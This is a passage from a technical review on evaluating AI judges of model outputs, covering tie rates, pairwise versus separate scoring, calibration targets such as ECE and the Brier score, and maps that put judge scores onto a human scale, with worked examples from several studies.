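No human raters took part in Landesberg's benchmark. It takes its stored reference scores as given, and they seem to come from an earlier study, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used the same five sets of answers (the four candidates and a deliberately bad one). In that study, GPT-5 assigned the reference scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The 16.1% is therefore the tie rate of another AI judge, although it is close to the share of ties among human votes on Chatbot Arena.

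The main judge may not have been GPT-5 either. Landesberg and Narayan's study used GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, and several of Landesberg's results fit that model better. GPT-5.2's scores correlated at 0.87 with the reference scores, so the main benchmark's overall correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low for GPT-5, especially against its own scores. In a separate trial on 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain by scoring answers separately, nearly four times the 21.0% in the main benchmark. When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against GPT-5.2, the correlations were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as in the main results. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how often a strong model ties, though it is still good evidence that a judge with a respectable overall correlation can make poor choices.

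### Comparing the answers directly

If a judge ties two answers only because its scores are coarse, it should be able to pick the better one when it sees both. Landesberg's 7,000 pairs provide a test, because the judge scored each answer separately and also compared the two directly. Direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the recovered gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed. Direct comparison named a winner in 97.9% of these and had an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy was 66.3% where the reference scores were closest and 94.1% where they were furthest apart.

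These results suggest that the tied scores hid differences between responses that the judge could recognise. However, if the stored scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, the test compared a small model's scores with GPT-5's verdicts, and some of the improvement comes from using a stronger model. If GPT-5 also wrote the reference scores, its verdicts would have an advantage when measured against them. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raise the recovered gain for both methods.

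The advantage of comparisons was smaller when there were four answers to choose from. On 3,741 prompts, ranking the answers by their results in the available comparisons raised the recovered gain from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, separate scores did better. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the gain with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons on 100 prompts, and GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons on 40. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These two trials were small, but they were a fairer test of the format because the same model did the scoring and the comparing.

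Landesberg also checked whether coarse scores explain the poor choices. Rounding the judge's scores to 20 evenly spaced levels left the recovered gain unchanged and the tie rate nearly unchanged. Landesberg concludes that coarseness doesn't fully explain the poor choices, but the scores already took only about 20 values, so rounding barely changed them. In a more informative calculation, which held the judge's random error fixed, the recovered gain was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Using 20 levels therefore reduces the gain only slightly, unless the judge bunches its scores on a few of them.

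Even when the judge gave two answers different scores, it ordered them correctly only 67.6% of the time. On a sample of 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### When a tie is the right answer

A low tie rate can also mean that a judge is picking winners between equally good responses. Landesberg's prompt allowed a tie only if two responses were "truly indistinguishable". In about 520 of the 7,000 pairs, both the separate scores and the reference scores were tied. The reported rates imply that direct comparison declared a tie in at most about 200 of these, so it named a winner in at least six out of ten. Some of those verdicts may reflect real differences that neither set of scores captured, but others could come from position bias. Gondara and colleagues found position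 bias in both of their comparison formats, though the favoured position differed between judges. Landesberg's 3.9% also counts only declared ties. Yu and colleagues, who counted verdicts that reversed when the responses swapped order, found far more.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested judges on pairs where a tie was the correct verdict. They took 200 answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset and made a second version of each, adding source labels or similar citation formatting without changing the content. The judges could declare a tie, but GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citation formatting 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

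Telling the judges more firmly to ignore citations removed this preference but led them to call ties when one answer was better. Zhao and colleagues had another 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step of the evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. Under the stricter instructions, the judges began to call these pairs ties. They still picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was wrong, so a developer who tested only for correctness would have missed the problem.

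Zhao and colleagues avoided most of these false ties by using two model calls for each comparison instead of one. The first call removes the citation formatting from both answers but keeps a record of any missing evidence, and the second compares the results. With this method, the judges chose the more complete answer in 96.5–100% of cases.

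## What it means for a judge to be calibrated

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, describe a calibrated prediction as one that people can take at face value. The word is less clear for AI judges, because developers use them to produce single scores, score gaps, probabilities and winners. A judge can get one of these right and the others wrong, so a developer who wants a calibrated judge could be aiming for any of five targets.

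| Target | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|
| Matching score distribution | Give each score as often as human raters do |
| Correct average scores | Give a 4 to responses whose human scores average 4, and likewise for every other score |
| Matching gap distribution | Produce each score gap as often as human raters do |
| Correct preference probabilities | Give answer A a 70% chance in pairs where 70% of raters prefer A, and likewise for every other probability |
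| Correct order | Score the response that raters prefer above the other one |

### Matching the distribution and predicting the score

If a developer randomly shuffles the human scores among 100 responses, the scores keep exactly the same distribution but contain no information about which responses are good. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives a formal version of this example, in which the forecasts are random draws from the overall distribution of outcomes. Such forecasts have marginal calibration, meaning they match the overall frequencies on average. They lack auto-calibration, the strictest standard, which requires the outcomes that follow any particular forecast to have the distribution it specified.

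A judge can match the average human score and still be uninformative. If human scores average 3.15, a judge that gives every response 3.15 matches that average exactly, but its scores have no spread, so it can't tell any two responses apart.

These two targets also conflict with each other. Let H be the human score and J the judge's score, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of r. A developer who multiplies the judge's score by b gets an average squared error of

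E[(H − bJ)²] = 1 − 2br + b²

The error is smallest when b = r, where it equals 1 − r² and the corrected scores have a standard deviation of r. To restore the full human spread, the developer has to set b = 1, which raises the error to 2(1 − r). At r = 0.5, the error is 0.75 when b = r and 1.0 when b = 1.

A formula from Gneiting and Resin shows where the extra error comes from:

squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

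Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the judge's score and the mean human score of the responses given that score. Discrimination is the variance of those means, so it measures how well the judge separates good responses from bad ones. Uncertainty is the variance of the human scores, which is 1 here. In the table, the mean human score is assumed to rise linearly with the judge's score.

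| Score given to each response (r = 0.5) | Spread | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best prediction, 0.5 × J | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Full spread, J | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled human scores | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human scores, rescaling them to the full spread of the human scores produces the same squared error as giving every response the human average. At lower correlations, rescaling produces a larger error. Many judges are near this point. Subasic and colleagues report a median rank correlation of 0.494 with human scores across their judges and datasets.

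The conflict also arises when the relationship between judge and human scores isn't linear. The variance of human scores has two parts: the variance of the mean human scores across judge scores, and the average variance among responses with the same judge score. If the mean human score at each judge score equals that judge score, the first part equals the variance of the judge's scores. The judge's scores can then vary as much as the human scores only if the second part is zero, which means the judge predicts every human score exactly.

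The best predictions shrink the scores more for some panels than for others. For the judge that Narayanan studied, the best predictions of the experts' scores would have about half the spread of the experts' actual scores. The judge's scores barely correlated with the crowdworkers' scores, so a correction fitted to the crowdworkers would give nearly every summary the same score.

A judge can meet both targets if it gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. With r = 0.5 and normally distributed scores, each distribution would have a mean of 0.5 × J and a variance of 0.75. The means are the best predictions, and the variance over all responses is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, as it is for human raters. But the developer has to keep the whole distribution, because drawing one score at random from each would produce a squared error of 1.5, twice that of the best prediction.

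### An early attempt to match human score frequencies

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, tested whether judges disagree with people mainly because the judges use some scores too often. They multiplied the judge's probability for each score by how often humans gave that score and divided by how often the judge gave it. They then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

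In the table of score distributions near the start, humans gave 30 responses a 3 and 25 a 4, while the judge gave 70 a 3 and 15 a 4. Suppose the judge gives a new response a 70% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4. The adjusted weights are 0.7 × 30/70 = 0.30 and 0.3 × 25/15 = 0.50. These rescale to 37.5% and 62.5%, so the most likely score changes from 3 to 4.

The adjustment assumes that the judge and the human raters have the same standards, so that both give a 4 to the same kind of text. Liu and colleagues tested it on scores for coherence. On HANNA, a set of 1,056 short stories, the average difference between the judge's score and the human score fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points. On the SummEval summaries, it rose from 0.78 to 0.86. They concluded that judges have different standards from people and that score frequencies aren't the main problem.

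The experiment shows that adjusting the frequencies leaves a lot of disagreement about individual texts, although it removed more than a quarter of the disagreement on HANNA. It doesn't show that different standards cause the rest, because random error in the judge's or the human scores would also lower the correlation and leave errors that no change in frequencies could remove. The increase in error on SummEval isn't surprising, because moving scores towards the human distribution can raise the error even when the standards are the same.

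### The argument for pairwise comparison

Liu and colleagues proposed comparing texts in pairs instead of scoring them. They expected judges' standards to be closer to people's in comparisons than in scores because developers train many language models on human preferences between pairs of responses. Correcting comparisons also takes less human data. Adjusting score frequencies requires knowing how often people give each score, but in comparisons, each position should win half the time if the order is random. A developer can therefore correct position bias by averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders. For Mistral 7B, this raised the correlation with human coherence scores on SummEval from 0.256 to 0.329.

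Liu and colleagues' method, PairS, sorts texts by comparing them two at a time and keeps several possible rankings open when the judge is unsure. With GPT-4-turbo, its rankings correlated better with human scores than direct scoring did on 10 of 11 criteria across three datasets, and equally well on the other. For coherence on SummEval, the correlation was 0.53 with PairS and 0.44 with direct scoring. There were more exceptions with smaller models. For the consistency of summaries, Mistral 7B's correlation was 0.37 with direct scoring and 0.30 with PairS. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the human raters giving 86.7% of the summaries a 5, which left few real differences to find.

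These results concern only the order of the texts, so they don't show whether the best one deserves a 5 or a 3. Liu and colleagues suggest turning ranks into scores by giving the lowest 10% a 1, the next 20% a 2, and so on, to match an expected human distribution. This restores the spread of human scores, but the wider spread also adds error when the ranking is imperfect.

Later studies give a mixed picture of pairwise comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs from MT-Bench, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten answer then won about 35% of the time in pairwise comparisons, but only 9% when the judges scored each answer separately. Some rewrites may have improved the answers, and a judge that barely distinguishes between answers would also rarely change its verdict,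 so the 9% alone isn't evidence of accuracy.

In another test, Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to consider only whether the answers followed formatting instructions, and used pairs in which both answers followed every instruction. The judges correctly gave both answers the same score 85–93% of the time when scoring them separately, but declared a tie only 2–7% of the time when comparing them directly.

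*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that judges' comparisons on software-engineering tasks were neither accurate nor consistent. In a review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues note that comparisons tend to agree with people better than scores given to each response separately, but are more easily swayed by length and tone, while separate scores are easier to manipulate with responses written to fool the judge. Comparison often helps a judge find the better response, but a developer has to check that it does on the task at hand.

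### Why matching single scores doesn't match the gaps

A developer who keeps separate scores might expect a judge with the human score distribution to have the human gap distribution too. But the gaps also depend on how similar the two scores in a pair tend to be. If each score has a standard deviation of s and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of c, then

variance of the gap = s² + s² − 2cs² = 2s²(1 − c)

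If a grader's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the gaps between paired responses have a standard deviation of 1.41 when the two scores are uncorrelated and 0.63 when their correlation is 0.8. Two graders can therefore have the same score distribution while one produces gaps more than twice as wide as the other's. The grader with the narrower gaps gives more weight to whatever the two responses share, such as an easy prompt.

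In Landesberg's benchmark, differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. With four answers per prompt, these shares correspond to values of c of about 0.65 and 0.75. The judge's gaps were about two-thirds as wide as the reference gaps. If a developer stretched the judge's scores until their overall spread matched that of the reference scores, the judge's gaps would go from too narrow to too wide, at √(0.26/0.19) = 1.17 times the width of the reference gaps.

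Correct average scores don't guarantee correct average gaps between answers either. Suppose a developer uses the same data to fit the straight line that best predicts the reference scores of single answers from the judge's scores. Landesberg's figures imply that when two answers to a prompt differ by 10 points on this corrected scale, their reference scores differ by only about 5 on average. This is because the judge's scores partly reflect the prompt, and information about the prompt helps predict the score of one answer but not the difference between two answers to the same prompt. In the extreme, a judge that gives every response the average human score for its prompt has correct average scores but ties every pair. A developer who needs accurate gaps therefore has to fit and test the correction on pairs.

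A judge can match the human distribution of score gaps without preferring the same responses as humans. If responses appear in random order, a gap of +2 is as common as a gap of −2, so a judge that reversed every human gap would have the same gap distribution as the human raters but choose the wrong response every time.

### What the right winner leaves out

A judge can also rank items correctly but get the size of the gaps between them wrong, like the one in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* that exaggerated the gap between raw and tidied code. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across quality criteria, where the judges gave high scores on the same criteria as people did, but the levels differed. These scores are averages over many conversations, so agreement on single conversations could be weaker.

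A judge can rank two models correctly and still give the wrong win rate. If 60% of raters prefer model A's answer on every prompt, a judge that always picks the majority's choice gives A a win rate of 100% instead of the 60% in the human votes.

To get 60%, the judge needs correct preference probabilities. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train judges to predict these in *Judging with Confidence*. A judge that gets the probability right for every pair is calibrated, but a judge can also be calibrated without doing so. When the order of the responses is random, raters prefer the first one half the time, so a judge that answers 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but can't predict which response raters will prefer. A judge that gives A a 70% chance in every pair is also calibrated if 90% of raters prefer A in half the pairs and 50% prefer it in the rest, since the average is 70%. But a developer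 can't use that judge to find the pairs on which raters disagree most.

Average scores and preference probabilities can favour different answers. Suppose six of ten raters score answer A one point above answer B, while the other four score B four points above A. Answer A has a preference probability of 0.6, but its average score is one point lower than B's. A developer therefore has to decide whether to count votes or average scores before checking whether a judge ranks the answers correctly.

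### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Researchers often measure preference probabilities with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group pairs by the judge's probability, compare the average probability in each group with the share of pairs in which the rater preferred answer A, and weight each difference by the size of the group:

ECE = sum over groups of (pairs in group / all pairs) × |share preferring A − average probability for A|

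The Brier score instead measures the error on each pair separately. It is the average of (probability for A − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the rater preferred A and 0 if they preferred B. Lower is better for both measures. In this example, one rater votes on each of ten pairs.

| Judge's probability for A | Pairs | Rater preferred A | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
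| 30% | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.85 |

The judge's probability matches the observed rate exactly in the 80% group and is off by 10 points in the other, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Its Brier score is (0.80 + 0.85) / 10 = 0.165. The next table compares it with two other judges on the same pairs.

| Judge | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 80% or 30%, as above | 0.05 | 0.165 |
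| Answers 100% or 0% for the same two groups | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Always answers 50% | 0 | 0.250 |

The judge that always answers 50% has the best ECE and the worst Brier score. The Brier score is a squared error, so it splits into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. For the judge in the example, these are 0.005, 0.09 and 0.25. ECE measures only miscalibration, so it is not enough on its own to choose a judge. ECE is also unreliable in small groups. Even if the true share for A is exactly 80%, exactly four of five votes will go to A only 41% of the time.

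ECE and the Brier score can also rank real judges differently. Li and colleagues calculate ECE from the judge's confidence in the winner it picks, using ten equal-width bins. When they asked Gemma-2-9B to reason and then state a probability, its ECE was 0.087 and its Brier score was 0.145. When they used the model's probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B", the ECE was worse, at 0.129, but the Brier score was slightly better, at 0.142. The preferences in this test came from Gemini 2.5 Flash simulating different types of rater, so the results don't show how well either method predicts people's preferences.

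Calibration scores also depend on the choice of labels. Li and colleagues calculate both measures against the majority vote, which penalises a judge for reporting the true split among raters. Suppose 70% of a large panel prefers the same response in every pair. The majority vote always matches that response, so a judge that correctly gives it a probability of 70% has an ECE of 0.30, while one that gives it 100% has an ECE of zero. To test preference probabilities, a developer should use individual raters' votes or compare the judge's probability with the share of votes, as Li and colleagues also do. When raters disagree, even a perfect judge can't reach a Brier score of zero on individual votes. The lowest possible score on pairs that split 70/30 is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

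### Which target each use needs

| Use | Target |
|---|---|
| Choosing the better of several answers | Correct order |
| Reporting a model's average score on the human scale | Correct average scores |
| Estimating how many responses raters would give a 1 | Matching score distribution |
| Estimating how often raters would see a tie or a large difference | Matching gap distribution |
| Estimating a win rate, or finding contested pairs to send to human raters | Correct preference probabilities |

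Rescaling a judge's scores alone won't help much with choosing answers, because an increasing calibration map keeps the scores in the same order. A judge that ranks answers poorly needs a better prompt, another format or a stronger model. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain from choosing among four answers requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42.

The order within each pair matters much less for average scores, since mistakes on individual responses can cancel out over many prompts. But the averages have to be correct for each model separately. If a judge scores one model half a point too high and another model half a point too low, its average over all responses can be correct even though it overstates the difference between the two models by a full point.

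A judge can estimate win rates accurately even if its probabilities are wrong on individual pairs, as long as the errors average out. Finding contested pairs is more demanding, because the judge has to give probabilities near 50% to the pairs on which raters are divided, and only those.

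## Mapping judge scores onto the human scale

A calibration map turns a judge's raw score into a score on the human scale. A developer fits the map to an anchor set. The simplest maps use only the judge's score, so two responses with the same raw score always get the same corrected score. To give them different scores, the map must also use a feature of the response, such as its length.

Most of these maps come from educational testing, where examiners use them to put different versions of an exam on one scale. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes a mistake that is just as easy to make with judges. Suppose a testing programme rescales its February and August scores so that both average 50. If the August candidates are stronger, a student gets a higher score by sitting the exam in February. A developer makes the same mistake by matching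 a judge's scores for a new model to human scores for an old one, because the map then removes any real improvement. To avoid this, the judge and the humans have to score the same responses.

In this hypothetical anchor set of 100 responses, the judge is lenient and gives half of them a 4.

| Score | Human count | Judge count | Average human score where the judge gave this score |
|---|---|---|---|
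| 1 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 35 | 15 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 3.73 |

The human scores average 3.05 and the judge's average 4.05. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 1.0.

### Straight-line maps

Mean and spread matching gives the judge's scores the same average and standard deviation as the human scores:

g(j) = μ_H + (σ_H / σ_J) × (j − μ_J)

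Here j is the judge's score, μ is an average and σ a standard deviation, with H for humans and J for the judge. In the example, the standard deviations are 1.12 and 0.80, so the slope is 1.39. A judge score of 5 becomes 3.05 + 1.39 × 0.95 = 4.37. A 2 becomes 0.20, which is below the bottom of the scale, so the developer would have to raise it to 1.

A least-squares line predicts the human score of each response as closely as a straight line can:

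g(j) = α + β × j, with α and β chosen to minimise the sum of (h − α − βj)²

The solution is β = r × σ_H / σ_J and α = μ_H − β × μ_J, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. In the example, r is 0.50, so the slope is 0.69, half as steep as before. A 5 becomes 3.71 and a 2 becomes 1.63. These predictions have lower error, but their spread is narrower than that of the human scores.

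Compression makes σ_J smaller, which raises the least-squares slope, while random error lowers it. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore misreads a slope far below 1 as a sign that the judge compresses its scores. A judge with half the human spread and a correlation of 0.5 has a slope of exactly 1, the same as a perfect judge. A developer can check for compression by comparing the standard deviations directly.

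A third line minimises the Wasserstein distance itself. To measure the distance for a given α and β, a computer sorts the corrected judge scores and the human scores from lowest to highest, pairs them in order, and averages the differences. It then searches for the α and β that make this average smallest. In the example, the best line is g(j) = j − 1, which reduces the distance from 1.0 to 0.3.

### Isotonic regression

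Isotonic regression drops the straight line and requires only that a higher judge score never gets a lower corrected score:

g = the non-decreasing function that minimises the sum of (h − g(j))²

The method starts with the average human score at each judge score, shown in the last column of the example table. Items the judge scored 3 have a human average of 2.00, lower than the 2.20 for items it scored 2, so the two groups are in the wrong order. The method merges them and gives both the combined average, (5 × 2.20 + 15 × 2.00) / 20 = 2.05. The remaining averages, 3.04 and 3.73, are already in increasing order, so no more merging is needed and the map is complete.

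*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to adjust the scores of three judges that graded medical diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel. The researchers fitted a separate map for each judge on each of four criteria, using 300 panel scores of AI diagnoses and 30 of ward diagnoses. The maps removed the average offset but narrowed the range of scores. The researchers attributed the narrowing to all the scores rising while the maximum stayed at 5. It probably also happened because isotonic regression predicts average human scores, which vary less than individual ones whenever judge and panel disagree.

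### Quantile matching

Quantile matching gives each judge score the human score at the same position in the distribution:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j. F_H⁻¹ maps that share to the lowest human score for which the share of human scores at or below it is at least as large. In the example, the human 1s cover the first 10% of the distribution, the 2s cover 10% to 30%, the 3s 30% to 65%, the 4s 65% to 90%, and the 5s 90% to 100%.

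| Judge score | Its range in the judge's distribution | Plain rule looks up | Result | Midpoint rule looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–5% | 5% | 1 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 5–20% | 20% | 2 | 12.5% | 2 |
| 4 | 20–70% | 70% | 4 | 45% | 3 |
| 5 | 70–100% | 100% | 5 | 85% | 4 |

The plain rule leaves the judge's 4s and 5s unchanged and reduces the distance only from 1.0 to 0.8. It uses the top of each score's range, so it treats all 50 of the judge's 4s as if they were at 70%, although they range from 20% to 70%. The more responses a judge gives the same score, the more the plain rule overrates them.

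The midpoint rule instead looks up the human score at the middle of each range, which reduces the distance to 0.3. It uses the percentile rank, which *Equating Test Scores (without IRT)* (Livingston, 2004) defines as the percentage of scores below a given score plus half the percentage equal to it. No non-decreasing map gets below 0.3 here, because the midpoint rule assigns each judge score the median of the human scores in its range, and the median minimises the average distance to those scores.

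Neither rule splits the 50 responses that the judge scored 4. The plain rule maps them all to 4 and the midpoint rule maps them all to 3, while the human raters gave each score to at most 35 responses. The remaining 0.3 comes from groups like this one, because the map has to give every response in a group the same new score.

*ActTraitBench* (2026), which uses judges to score the personality traits of language models, replaces each judge score with the average of the human scores in its range. In the example, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 1, 1.67, 2.90 and 4.33. The overall average then matches the human average exactly, but the distance is slightly larger, at 0.38.

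The table compares the maps on the same 100 responses. The last column is the average squared difference between each response's corrected score and its human score.

| Map | 2 becomes | 3 becomes | 4 becomes | 5 becomes | Wasserstein distance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean and spread | 0.20 | 1.59 | 2.98 | 4.37 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Least-squares line | 1.63 | 2.32 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
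| Line fitted to the distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.05 | 2.05 | 3.04 | 3.73 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Quantile matching, plain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.92 |
| Quantile matching, midpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Isotonic regression has the lowest squared error, but part of its lead over the least-squares line comes from fitting noise. The judge gave only five 2s, and among new responses, the average human score for those it rates 2 could easily be below the average for those it rates 3. Quantile matching is also more sensitive to sampling error than a line, because it has to estimate a value for every point on the scale (Albano, 2016, *equate Package Vignette*).

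Quantile matching, mean and spread matching, and the line fitted to the distance do not use the pairing between a response's judge score and its human score, so all three would produce the same map even if the judge had given its 5s to the worst responses. Morandi is wrong to add that quantile matching can send a response with a high judge score to a low corrected score and the reverse, because the map never decreases. Any error in the order of the corrected scores was already present in the judge's scores.

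### What a map does to a response pair

An increasing map never reverses a winner or breaks a tie. If the example's responses were paired at random, the judge would give both responses the same score in 36.5% of pairs, and the human raters would do so in 24.5%. The midpoint rule removes 70% of the distance between the distributions but leaves the judge's tie rate at 36.5%.

Some maps add ties. Isotonic regression gave the judge's 2s and 3s the same corrected score, so every pair scored 3 and 2 became a tie. Rounding the least-squares scores to whole numbers would have the same effect. With very few anchors, a least-squares line can also slope downwards by chance, which reverses every winner.

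Mapping judge scores changes the gaps between them. A straight-line map multiplies every gap by its slope, since the constant cancels out. A gap of 1 becomes 1.39 with mean and spread matching and 0.69 with least squares. With a curved map, the change depends on where the two scores fall on the scale. The plain quantile rule doubles the gap between a 3 and a 4 but leaves the gap between a 4 and a 5 at 1.

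To break ties, a developer needs more than one number from the judge. Subasic and colleagues have a version of quantile matching that uses the judge's probability for each score. It corrects every possible score, then averages the results, weighted by those probabilities. Two responses whose most likely score is 4 can then get different corrected scores. This version can also change which response wins. Under the plain rule from the example, which turns 3, 4 and 5 into 2, 4 and 5, a response that is certain to get a 4 keeps its 4. A response with a 45% chance of a 3 and a 55% chance of a 5 has a higher raw average, at 4.1, but a lower corrected average, at 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 5 = 3.65.

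Some judges compare the two responses directly and give a signed preference score d, such as +2 for "A is better" and −2 for "B is better". Which response is called A is arbitrary, so a map for these scores must treat both orders alike:

g(−d) = −g(d)

The map g(d) = 0.5 + d breaks this rule. It turns +1 into +1.5 and −1 into −0.5, so the same preference looks three times as strong when the better response is called A. The rule also implies g(0) = 0, so a tie in the judge's scores maps to a tie on the human scale.

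A developer can enforce the rule by entering every anchor pair twice, once as (d, h) and once as (−d, −h), where h is the human preference score. The least-squares line then passes through the origin with a slope of Σdh / Σd². The copies add no information, so the sample size for 50 anchor pairs is still 50. If the judge has position bias, the developer should average its scores over both presentation orders before fitting the map.

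Quantile matching needs the midpoint rule here. Suppose the judge's scores are −1, 0 and +1 in 40%, 20% and 40% of the mirrored pairs, and the human scores are −1, 0 and +1 in 45%, 10% and 45%. The plain rule maps the judge's ties to the human score at the 60th percentile, which is +1, so every tie becomes a win for A. The midpoint rule uses the middle of the judge's ties, the 50th percentile, where the human score is 0. Even the midpoint rule fails if the human raters had no tie option, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, because the 50th percentile then falls on the boundary between −1 and +1. The developer then has to set g(0) to 0 by hand.

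### Choosing a map and an anchor set for judges of conversations

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of map and the number of anchors affect the result. They used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, taken from the CANDOR collection. The human score for each conversation comes from the participants' survey answers about how well it went. Four open models scored the conversations from 0 to 10, in separate runs using the audio, the transcript or both. Their rank correlations with the human scores were low, from 0.09 to 0.32.

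For each judge, Züfle and colleagues fitted maps to 8, 32 or 128 anchors and measured the Wasserstein distance on the remaining conversations. They picked the anchors at random or by a search that tried 1,000 random sets and kept the one that worked best for the other judges. The table gives the average distance over all judges, apparently in points on the 0–10 scale.

| Map | Random, 8 | Random, 32 | Random, 128 | Searched, 8 | Searched, 32 | Searched, 128 |
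|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Least-squares line | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Mean and spread | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Line fitted to the distance | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

With random anchors, the least-squares line was worse than no map, and more anchors didn't help. The low correlations explain this. At a correlation of 0.3, scores mapped with a least-squares line have only 30% of the spread of the human scores, so nearly every conversation gets a score close to the average. The human scores in the anchor set that Züfle and colleagues released have a standard deviation of 0.94 points. If these scores are roughly normal, giving every conversation the average would produce a distance of about 0.75, close to the 0.73 in the table.

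A map that matched the judge's lowest and highest anchor scores to the human ones did even worse, with a distance of 1.11 for 32 random anchors. This map depends entirely on two extreme conversations.

Züfle and colleagues chose 32 anchors to balance the noise of small sets against the cost of labelling large ones. The table supports this choice if the developer searches for good anchors. With the line fitted to the distance, 32 searched anchors did as well as 128 random ones. With random anchors, going from 32 to 128 still improved the results.

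For new judges, Züfle and colleagues recommend matching the mean and spread of the judge's scores to those of the human scores on their fixed set of 32 conversations. This did slightly worse than fitting a line to minimize the distance (0.48 compared with 0.41), but it uses a formula instead of a search. The set includes the human scores, so the remaining work is running the judge on nearly 18 hours of conversation.

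They then tested whether maps fitted to CANDOR would work on a different kind of conversation. They collected 200 phone-style conversations in which a caller booked or changed a flight with either a human agent or one of four AI systems. Human raters compared pairs of conversations about the same task and said which agent handled it better and which sounded more human. They used none of these conversations to fit the maps. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between one judge's scores and another's.

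| What the judges scored | No map | Mean and spread | Line fitted to the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 1.44 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Sounding human | 3.08 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Handling the task | 2.31 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

The judges' distributions became much more alike, but most judges still couldn't reliably pick the conversation people preferred. On handling the task, they picked it in 38% to 65% of pairs, while always picking the shorter conversation was right in 65% and human raters matched the majority in 84%. On sounding human, the judges were right in 38% to 67% of pairs, compared with 60% for always picking the shorter conversation and 87% for human raters. Of 18 results, only three were significantly better than chance, and these came from each judge's best prompt. Some of the lowest figures may reflect tied scores, if Züfle and colleagues counted ties as wrong. The maps couldn't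 have improved any of these figures, because they keep the two conversations in each pair in the same order.

The test also compared the judges only with one another, since the human raters in this set gave no scores. A map that gave every conversation a 7 would reduce the distance between judges to zero, whatever scores people would have given. Agreement between judges can therefore be misleading. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared judges with people on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. For linguistic acceptability, the average correlation was 0.356 between two judges and 0.357 between two people, but the correlation between a judge and a person was only 0.207.

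### A comparison of methods on five datasets

The broadest comparison of calibration maps comes from Subasic and colleagues. They used five datasets in which people had scored responses from 1 to 5:

- BiGGen Bench, which has a separate rubric for each prompt
- FLASK, which covers skills such as logic and factual accuracy
- HelpSteer2, with five criteria such as helpfulness
- SummEval, with four criteria for news summaries
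- UPHELD, which covers replies in longer conversations

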